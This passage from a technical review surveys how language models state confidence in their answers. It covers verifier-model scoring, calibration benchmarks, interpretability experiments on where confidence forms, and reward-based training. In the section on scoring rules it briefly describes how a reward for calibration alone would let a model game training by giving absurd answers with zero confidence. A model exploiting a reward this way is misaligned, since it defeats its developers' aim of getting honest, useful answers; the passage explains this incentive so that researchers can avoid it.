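The trained system ranked errors fairly well on a new type of document, reaching an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining. Its calibration was poor on the receipts, with an ECE of 0.237, but Kumar reduced the ECE to 0.025 by refitting its confidence scores on labeled receipts. A team that adopts such a classifier should expect to recalibrate it for each new type of document.

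### Asking another model to check the record

Goh and Mueller avoid marked data altogether. Their method, CONSTRUCT, sends the finished record to a verifier model with the original prompt, document and schema. The verifier gets five separate prompts, which run in parallel:

1. Argue why the record might be wrong, then score the whole record from 0 to 100.
2. Explain what might be wrong with each field, then score it from 0 to 100.
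3. Rate each field in words, from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0).
4. List the fields that seem wrong, then score the whole record from 0 to 100.
5. Assess the evidence for each field, list the doubtful ones, then rate the whole record from 0 to 10.

Four of these prompts produce a score for each field, and the field's final score is their average. Prompts 2 and 3 produce the score directly. For prompts 4 and 5, the program gives a field 0.1 if the verifier listed it and 0.9 if not. Suppose the verifier scores the Harlow currency at 60, rates it "Uncertain" (0.25), and lists it under prompt 4 but not under prompt 5. The final score is (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.46.

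The score for the whole record averages the verdicts from prompts 1, 4 and 5 with the harmonic mean of the field scores from each of prompts 2 and 3. A single low value pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. For field scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.30, while the ordinary average is 0.70. The harmonic mean therefore suits a record that counts as wrong if any field is wrong.

GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and three Gemini models extracted the test records from four datasets, and GPT-4.1 mini was the verifier in every case. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records on every dataset and model. It also beat both field-level methods that Goh and Mueller compared it with. One uses a single call to a judge model to rate all fields, and the other uses a separate call for each field.

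Separate calls consistently found wrong fields better than a single call. Goh and Mueller suggest that a single call forces the model to divide its processing among too many fields, though they didn't test this explanation directly. Separate calls are also expensive, and one company with more than 50 fields per record ran into its provider's usage limits. CONSTRUCT needs five calls however many fields there are. Removing any one of its prompts lowered AUROC by a relative 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding more prompts raised it by less than 1%.

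These results are limited evidence about confidence fields because the comparison includes neither a number written by the model that produced the record nor a measure of agreement among repeated samples. The rival judge also had a weaker prompt, which covered the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" of the response, while CONSTRUCT's prompts focused on whether the values were correct. Some of CONSTRUCT's lead may therefore come from its better prompts.

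In *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, a post on Cleanlab's website, Goh and Mueller (2025) present the same benchmark as a test of the company's own product, the Trustworthy Language Model. They claim it has 25% better precision and recall than the alternatives. The code for CONSTRUCT and the benchmark is public, so others can check the claim. At least one dataset seems to be small, because the accuracies reported for the insurance claims are consistent with a set of only 30 documents.

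The published examples for CONSTRUCT include a success and a failure. Given a message about a "sex education seminar", GPT-4.1 mini put "sex" in the field for a person's sex, and CONSTRUCT scored that value at 0.05. In the same record, the model wrote "NE Northeast" where the correct value was "Northeast", and CONSTRUCT scored that error at 0.75.

### Trivia answers where the written number won

Meyer and colleagues at DreamAI found that written confidence ranked answers far better than sampling did. In their trivia study, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 returned each answer and its confidence in one JSON response. Of the 99 questions covered by the results, DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet got eight wrong.

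| Score | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), written in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of written confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

The repeated errors described earlier explain much of the weakness of sampling. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors were unanimous, so they would have tied with the correct answers even if every correct answer had also been unanimous. This limits AUROC to (5 + 4 × ½) / 9 = 0.78, close to the actual 0.765. For Sonnet, two of eight errors were unanimous, which limits AUROC to 0.875.

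All these figures are rough because there were so few errors. The standard error of DeepSeek's 0.765 is about 0.07, so the written number's lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Averaging the written number with agreement helped DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable.

The written numbers also depended on wording. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for P(True) again, once with a paraphrase and once as the chance that the answer was wrong. The score moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A team that edits its prompt should check its threshold again, even if the ranking stays good.

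A longer output gave a similar but less certain result. DeepSeek wrote five biographical claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Among the 88 claims that a Wikipedia article could settle, AUROC was 0.884. Only five of these 88 claims were false, and one of the five had a confidence of at least 0.90.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that measured both written confidence and sampling agreement reached different results:

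| Study | Task | Samples and temperature | Written, AUROC | Agreement, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Song, nine open models | Text classification | 10 at 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.569 |
| Kumar, GPT-4o | Invoice fields | 5 at 0 to 1 | 0.692 | 0.744 |
| Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash | Trivia | 3 at 0.8 | 0.956 | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 3 at the default | 0.937 | 0.790 |

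The task probably explains much of the spread in the written numbers. Trivia questions range from famous facts to obscure ones, and earlier evidence suggests that written confidence mainly reflects how hard a question is. In classification, the uncertainty is often between neighbouring labels, such as "positive" and "very positive", and in extraction it may come from a misread character. A model that can detect an obscure question may have no similar signal when it picks the wrong neighbouring label or copies a damaged digit.

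The models also differ, since DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent commercial systems and most of the open models are small. But size alone doesn't predict how good the written number is. Among the open models, Gemma 4 E4B had the highest AUROC for a percentage after the label, at 0.748, while the much larger Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.688. No study here ran the same models on both trivia and invoices, so the effects of task and model can't be separated.

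Temperature helps explain why agreement among ten samples did so badly as a confidence measure in classification. Suppose a model gives one label a probability of 0.8 and the only other label 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and all ten samples agree about 55% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they would all agree only 11% of the time. The measured ECE of 0.254, at an accuracy of 0.72, is consistent with an average agreement of about 0.98. Most values were therefore tied at or near full agreement, and the AUROC for Gemma 4 31B was 0.515, almost the same as guessing.

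In the same experiment, label likelihoods from the same models reached 0.764. They describe nearly the same answer distribution that the samples estimate, so the sampling lost information that was available. The result is therefore evidence against using ten samples at a low temperature, not against the answer distribution as a source of confidence. Cook and Song acknowledge that they tried only one sampling setting.

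The number of samples matters as well, since three or five runs leave many right and wrong values with the same score.

Errors in the reference answers can change a result as much as the factors above. Before the manual check, DeepSeek appeared to have made 14 errors, but four of those answers were right. A score that ranks the ten real errors below every correct answer has a true AUROC of 1. If it treats the four mislabelled answers like any other correct answer, its measured AUROC is (10 + 4 × ½) / 14 = 0.86. Meyer and colleagues corrected these four labels, but any wrong answer that the program had accepted would have stayed labelled as correct.

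Cook and Song used the labels of their public datasets almost unchanged. Goh and Mueller report substantial errors in every public benchmark for structured outputs that they examined. In one, the reference answer gives the date of an examination as a person's date of birth, and in another it gives the end date of a lease as "five years".

Studies also differ in how they handle unreadable confidence scores. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a study of reasoning models, found that 27% of written scores from 0 to 100 were unreadable, compared with 0.01% for P(True). The rate for written scores ranged from under 1% to 56% depending on the model. Cook and Song count an unreadable confidence as 100%, which can make written confidence look worse than it is. A schema that requires a number removes most of this problem in practice.

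### Newer commercial models

For many recent commercial models, nobody outside the provider can compare written numbers with token probabilities. Goh and Mueller had to leave out token probabilities for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because the interfaces didn't return them, and they note that Anthropic's interface doesn't return them for any model. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *I-CALM*.

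Zong and colleagues' experiment on PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects, shows how well written confidence alone can filter out wrong answers. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when simply asked, and 53% of those answers were wrong. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest written confidence lowered the error rate to 32%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keeping the top 71% lowered it from 44% to 33%. Filtering clearly helped, but about a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. Token probabilities were available only for Llama 3 8B, a much older open model, where they were better calibrated than the written confidence.

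Sampling may also be hard to control on such models. Claude Sonnet 5 did not accept a temperature setting in the trivia study, so Meyer and colleagues had to use the provider's setting.

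## Where the written number comes from inside the network

In the comparisons above, written confidence and token probability often rank answers differently. The rankings would be much the same if a model's written confidence came directly from the probability of its own answer. Researchers can't identify the number's source from outputs alone, so several groups have looked for it inside open-weight models.

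It is an open question whether the network computes its confidence only when it reaches the request for a number, or computes it while processing the answer and stores the result. It is also unclear whether the number reflects the token probabilities that produced the answer or a separate evaluation of the completed answer.

For every token in the text, the network holds a list of several thousand values, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Attention updates a token's activations using those of earlier tokens, but never those of later ones. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to the activations during a run to see whether the output changes. Patching means copying activations from one run into another for the same purpose. A successful probe shows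 only that the information is present in the activations, whereas steering and patching can show that the network uses it.

### Stored after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran six kinds of experiment on these questions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Dharshan Kumaran also leads three of the other studies below, so agreement among the four studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

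Gemma first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then showed it each question with its own answer and asked for a rating in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. In outline, with an invented question, the prompt looked like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of France?
Answer: Paris⏎            <- newline after the answer
Rate how likely the answer above is to be correct ...
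Confidence:               <- final colon; the rating comes next
```

The newline comes before the request for a rating, so its activations can't depend on that request. If those activations already represent confidence, the network must have formed it before processing the request.

Kumaran and colleagues computed a steering vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for 25 questions with the lowest. Adding this vector at the newline raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect at the newline peaked in layers 21 to 25, and the effect at the final colon peaked in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the information moves from the newline to the colon. Steering the token just after the newline had no effect.

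In the patching experiment, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. In a related test, replacing the newline's activations with an average over many questions partly disrupted the ratings.

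The newline seems to carry something about confidence that transfers between unrelated questions. Researchers tested whether it holds only the answer's content, from which a later step works out the rating, by copying its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating on a high-confidence question, although that question and its answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question didn't have this effect.

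Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon to the newline | about 21% |
| Newline to the answer | about 20% |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute its confidence on request. Their evidence is convincing for the final colon, but results from the longer prompt suggest that other tokens in the request also matter. Blocking all attention to the answer changed about 70% of ratings. When only the newline could attend to the answer, about 40% still changed. Tokens within the request must therefore also draw on the answer, and some of the evaluation may happen there. Kumaran and colleagues call storage the dominant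 route but don't rule out others.

The main pattern also appeared with ratings from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was less clear in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping activations at the newline had an effect, but replacing them with an average did not. Probes could predict the rating from many places in the reasoning text, most accurately from its last token, so the newline was probably not the only place where the model stored this information.

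### A readout or a separate evaluation

The answer's logprobs predict the rating poorly, which is evidence against the rating being a readout of token probability. Kumaran and colleagues regressed the ratings on the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the logprobs, and on the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

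The gap between 10% and 38% is less informative than it looks. The activations are thousands of values that may also encode the topic and type of answer, so they have many more ways to predict a rating than the six logprob summaries do. The logprobs' low figure is better evidence against a simple readout, although part of the unexplained variance comes from the ratings themselves, which changed with the prompt. When Gemma rated the same answers under two versions of the prompt, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other.

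The mean logprob separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the rating did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), so a richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate.

A more direct test intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the rating were read from those probabilities, interventions there should change it. Steering, patching and averaging at that colon left the rating unchanged, while the same interventions at the newline changed it. A probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75% at the newline under the same regression settings. So some information about the rating exists before the answer, but the network doesn't seem to use it when writing the rating.

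These results suggest that the number does not reflect the process that produced the answer. In the Harlow record, the 70/30 split between 4 March and 3 April arises when the network computes the probabilities for the month. A confidence written later would come mainly from assessing "2026-03-04" as finished text, which could miss the split. This would also explain why models in Kim and Kang's experiment wrote almost the same number whether they had just produced their answer or received it back.

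The test is incomplete, though, because the network computes only the first answer token's probabilities at the colon. It computes those of later tokens at positions within the answer. Steering at the first answer token had no effect, but steering at the last one did. The last token holds both the end of the answer's content and whatever the network has computed along the way, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the effect. Uncertainty that arises partway through a value, as with the Harlow month, might still affect the number through those later tokens.

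Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) got a different result with multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B four options per question and examined its activations at the same colon before the answer. These activations explained 39% of the variance in written confidence, including 27 percentage points that the option probabilities could not explain. No finished answer exists at that position, so the information can't come from evaluating one.

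The likely reason is that a list of options lets the network assess possible answers before choosing. Probes found almost nothing at the last token of the question, before the options appeared. In free-text trivia, the model has no candidate to assess until it starts writing one. By analogy, confidence in a currency code from a fixed list might form before the model writes the value, while confidence in a vendor's name might form mostly afterwards.

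The multiple-choice study also steered the model at this colon, after adding a fifth option that let it decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. But the steering pattern came from option probabilities, and the experiment measured the model's choice of option rather than a written number. It therefore shows that intervening at the colon affects whether Gemma answers, which doesn't contradict the finding that intervening there did not change written ratings in trivia.

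### Standing by an answer and being right

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's separate evaluation of its answer mostly measures its commitment to that answer. The evaluation would be valuable if it assessed whether the answer is true. In the study, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. A later prompt showed each model its answer and let it either pass the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

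Written confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For the probability of the chosen option, the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

A gap like this can arise even if the number is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model writes 0.7 beside half its answers and 0.8 beside the rest, and those answers are correct 70% and 80% of the time. If the model withholds every answer rated below 0.75, the number predicts whether an answer is withheld with an AUROC of 1.0, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57, because many answers rated 0.7 are right and some rated 0.8 are wrong.

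Kumaran tried to remove this problem in the four non-reasoning models by subtracting the part of written confidence that the option probabilities could predict, then testing the remainder. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

So the number reflects something that affects the model's behavior but doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. Kumaran describes this as readiness to commit to the answer. It could also be an ordinary error of judgement. If a wrong answer resembles familiar text, for example, the model might rate it highly and later keep it for the same reason. Either explanation would produce the same result, and in both cases a 0.92 beside the Harlow date might be better evidence of whether the model would keep that date on a second look than of whether the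 date is correct.

Probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer also predicted whether the model would later withhold that answer (AUROC 0.94) better than whether it was correct (0.66), even though the prompt had not yet mentioned the option to withhold. Steering the activations along a pattern specific to written confidence changed how often Gemma withheld its answers.

Token probabilities seem to stay closer to the evidence, at least on simple tasks. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested four models that accept images. In one task, a model decided which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax, ℓ_A − ℓ_B, which equals ln(P(A)/P(B)).

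The strictest test used mistakes on easy images. If the difference in scores measures noisy evidence, a model should get an easy image wrong only when the noise is just strong enough to change the answer. As images get easier, the difference should therefore grow on correct answers and shrink on wrong ones. A score that mixed in irrelevant preferences would not generally behave this way. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the expected pattern in all three visual tasks and when comparing city populations. The other models mostly did too, with one exception.

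The pattern did not hold for more complex scenes that the researchers had blurred. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no clear prediction there. Correct answers still tended to have larger score differences.

The contrast task also shows that a good internal signal needn't lead to good decisions. The researchers told the model to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of those were correct. It withheld mainly the answers with the weakest signal, but its threshold was far too strict. The researchers did not study written numbers, which they suggest may draw on additional calculations.

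### Directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) make the stronger claim that models encode how likely they are to be right, but that the number they write largely doesn't reflect it. Their evidence comes from three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The geometric results below are for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has had no instruction tuning.

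They estimated the model's accuracy on each question from 50 sampled answers and fitted a probe to predict it from the activations. The prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model wrote when asked to rate a question without answering it. Miao and Ungar then compared the weights of the two probes, a and b, using cosine similarity:

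cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between the directions for accuracy and written confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. Miao and Ungar infer that accuracy and written confidence occupy separate directions.

A cosine near zero between the accuracy and confidence probes is weak evidence that the network has a special arrangement for keeping the two apart, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. Activations in Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584 values per token, and the cosine of two random directions in that space is typically within about 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017 of zero. A cosine below 0.04 shows only that the two probes' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal.

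A cosine near 0 between two probes does not show that the quantities they predict are unrelated. If one probe reads only the first activation and the other reads only the second, their cosine is exactly 0, but if those activations have a correlation of 0.9, so do the probes' predictions. Comparing written confidence with accuracy directly is a better way to test whether one follows the other, and earlier sections described many models whose numbers rank answers better than chance.

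Miao and Ungar's results also depend on how they define a direction. In a second analysis, they defined the confidence direction as the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and the accuracy direction as the same difference for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated the question, the cosine between these directions was +0.26 at layer 21. The two probes had been nearly at right angles in the same model and layer.

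When the model was asked to solve the problem and rate its confidence together, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". The fall from +0.26 to −0.63 compares the extreme values from two different layers, so it exaggerates the change in any single layer. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the effect comes from the combined request, and the experiment doesn't show that writing out the reasoning causes it.

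If this reversal carried over to the output, wrong answers would tend to get higher confidence numbers than right ones, and AUROC would fall below 0.5. The instruction-tuned models in Burleigh's grading study and Meyer and colleagues' trivia study wrote their answer and confidence in one response, and their confidence numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones well above chance. Those models differ from a 7-billion-parameter base model in size and training, so their results don't refute the geometric finding. But they are evidence against treating it as a general reason to ask for confidence in a separate call, which had no consistent advantage in the trivia study.

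The steering experiments are more persuasive because they change the number. On mathematics questions, steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence from 18% to 86% when the model only gave ratings. Activation patterns from mathematics questions also worked on trivia questions, although they changed Qwen's confidence much less than Llama's. Patterns from the base models also affected the instruction-tuned versions. These results show that a general shift in the activations can raise or lower the written number without a change in the question.

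### Components that raise the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for such shifts. They used the 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that differed only in containing the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. This selection covers only one kind of overconfidence, and other kinds could come from different components.

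The search needed a continuous measure of confidence, so Zhao and colleagues used the scores that the network gives to possible ratings before the softmax:

L = mean score of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean score of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

A rating with more than one token was given the score of its first token. When the correct answer was substituted, the change in L correlated with the change in the written rating at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

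They treated the network as a graph with more than half a million connections and estimated how much each contributed to L. Fewer than 1% of the connections could reproduce at least 70% of the difference that the substitution made. Removing 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of L. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across the three question sets.

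This fits with the network storing confidence after the answer, but doesn't test that idea. Zhao and colleagues intervened at the last token of the prompt, where the network prepares the rating. Information from an earlier position could reach that token, and these components could then push the rating up.

Changing the ten leading components greatly improved calibration on PopQA:

| Llama 3.2 3B | ECE | Brier |
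|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Replace the activations with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steer with moderate strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |

The near-perfect ECE of 0.018 may come partly from writing similar low numbers everywhere, just as the earlier model A got an ECE of 0 by writing 0.80 beside every value. Moderate steering gave a worse ECE but a better Brier score, which suggests it preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Neither metric measures ranking directly, so these results don't establish that either intervention would help a reviewer find more errors.

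### From these experiments to a JSON record

The studies find that written confidence is more than a readout of the answer's token probability, that the network holds information about this confidence before writing the number, and that changing the activations can change the number without changing the answer. They differ on how good the underlying evaluation is. The paper on storage describes it as "sophisticated self-evaluation", while Kumaran's study of commitment finds that its distinctive part is almost unrelated to correctness. Both can be true if the network computes an elaborate assessment that is often wrong.

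For models that reason at length, some of the assessment may be in the visible text. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) found that a separate model reading the reasoning trace gave much the same confidence as the model that wrote it. A model could therefore produce its number largely by summarising the doubts and alternatives in the trace, without private access to how it reached its answer. This fits the Magistral results, in which information about confidence was spread across the reasoning. Token probability is also a less useful alternative in such models, as written confidence ranked answers better in four of seven cases in Kumaran's tests.

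None of these experiments tested a confidence field in a JSON record. They used one question and at most one rating at a time, and the published prompts from the storage experiments are plain text. Two differences could matter for the Harlow record.

A developer normally supplies the schema before the model writes anything, so the model sees the request for confidence before it writes the value. The network could then prepare a confidence at any point, and finding one immediately after the value would no longer show that it had formed without a request. The closest case is the first stage of the storage study, where the confidence instructions came at the start of the prompt and Gemma wrote its answer and rating in the same run. The answer's mean logprob explained only 4.9% of the variance in those ratings, so written confidence was weakly linked to token probability in that format too.

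Second, a record has several values. If the storage account applies here, the closing quotation mark after the date might serve the same function as the newline, and a confidence field directly after the date would be only a few tokens away from it. If all four confidence fields came at the end, the network would have to retrieve four assessments and match each one to its field. Nobody has tested whether it can do this, or whether the number beside the date is also affected by confidence in the vendor or the total.

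## Training models to write better numbers

The most direct way to improve a model's confidence numbers is to train the model on them, but the usual stages of training don't do this.

A model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. If a text reads "I'm 95% sure the meeting is on Tuesday", training raises the probability of "95" in that position whether or not the meeting was on Tuesday. The model learns how often each number appears in such text, but nothing at this stage compares the number with an error rate. Later stages often use human ratings, and *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models may overstate their confidence because raters prefer text with few signs of doubt.

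Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct invoice date gets 1 whether the model gives it a confidence of 0.99 or 0.30.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Qwen 2.5 7B using HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. After training with the simple reward, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. Its confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by writing 1.0 beside every answer.

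### A score that rewards the true probability

Training a model to write better confidence numbers requires a reward that depends on those numbers, and some obvious choices of reward make them worse. Suppose an invoice date has a 0.7 chance of being right. The table gives the expected penalty for four possible numbers under two rules. One rule uses the squared difference between the number and the outcome (the Brier score), and the other uses the absolute difference.

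| Number written | Expected squared difference | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.273 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The squared difference is lowest at 0.70, as follows from the Brier score formula given earlier. The plain difference is lowest at 1.00, so training on it would teach the model to overstate its confidence. Only the squared difference is a proper scoring rule.

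A proper scoring rule is a bad reward on its own, because the model also chooses the answer. It loses 0.21 on average if it gives its best guess at the date with an honest confidence of 0.7, but nothing if it gives an absurd date with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, give models an incentive to do this.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

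Damani and colleagues therefore keep the reward for correctness and subtract the squared difference. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the confidence,

reward = z − (c − z)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model writes c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A date with a 0.7 chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, while an absurd date with no chance of being right earns 0. The model does best by giving its most probable answer with an accurate confidence number.

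The logarithmic score is also proper, but it lacks this property, and its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, even when the stated confidence is accurate. The absurd answer with a confidence of 0 still earns 0, so it becomes the better choice.

Damani and colleagues had the model reason, give its answer, discuss its uncertainty and then write the number. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets, which included trivia, mathematics and science questions.

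| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On the familiar task, the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks the ranking remained good, but an ECE of 0.21 is too large for a developer to rely on the numbers as stated. A team with labelled examples from the new task could recalibrate them.

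RLCR's ranking gains look smaller when compared with other confidence scores. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the answer ranked the correctness-only model's answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's written confidence ranked its own. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, a separate classifier reached 0.78 on familiar problems, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The classifier did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks in both experiments, and it requires a second model.

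Some of the improvement comes from the discussion of uncertainty before the number, which a compact JSON record would leave out. Without this discussion, RLCR's ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on unfamiliar tasks. Adding the same discussion to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34 and 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Fine-tuning on sampled confidences

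Hager and colleagues use fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce prepared examples. Someone has to decide what confidence each example should contain, and their method gets it from repeated sampling:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. Compute each answer's share of the samples.
3. Fit isotonic regression on labelled answers to turn each share into a probability of being correct.
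4. Convert that probability to one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
5. Fine-tune the model on the answers with these phrases attached.

The trained model needs only one response per question. The baseline is the untrained model, prompted for the same five phrases. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, and SocialIQA has questions about social situations.

| Model and questions | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained |
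|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

The ranking improved in all four cases, and it also beat a semantic clustering method that needs 20 samples for every new question. Hager and colleagues see no notable loss of accuracy, but the trained model was less accurate than the prompted one in every case, by 8 points for Llama on MMLU. A developer would have to weigh the lost accuracy against the better ranking.

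Wrong answers in the training examples seem to contribute to the trade-off between AUROC and accuracy. In an experiment with a smaller model, allowing up to three wrong answers per question instead of none increased AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

The recalibration step raised Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. It uses isotonic regression, which can't reverse the order of the shares but does change which of the five phrases each example gets, and so what the model learns.

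There is less evidence for calibration. Hager and colleagues report no ECE because confidence phrases have no obvious numeric value, but accuracy generally rose with the stated confidence level. All these results come from familiar kinds of question, and unfamiliar tasks remain for future work.

### The numbers a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of those numbers before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the numbers were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

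They show that such a prior slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes the number cᵢ, let uᵢ be the expected reward for writing it, and let J be the average reward over all the numbers the model might write. The slope that training follows for cᵢ is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J).

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 98% of responses and 0.30 in the other 2%. The slope for 0.30, the better number, is only 0.008, compared with 0.106 if the model wrote the two numbers equally often. In 85% of groups of eight responses, 0.30 wouldn't appear.

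In training runs with three such methods, ECE fell as intended, but AUROC also fell, from around 0.72 to around 0.66. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models adjusted their average confidence without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their own tests on mathematics benchmarks, however, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The difference may come from the choice of questions. The training runs discarded groups in which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, whereas the benchmarks include easy and very hard questions, so a model can raise its AUROC on them just by recognising how difficult each question is.

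Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. If q is the share of correct answers and z marks whether a particular answer is correct, the number attached to that answer is

c = 0.5q + 0.5z.

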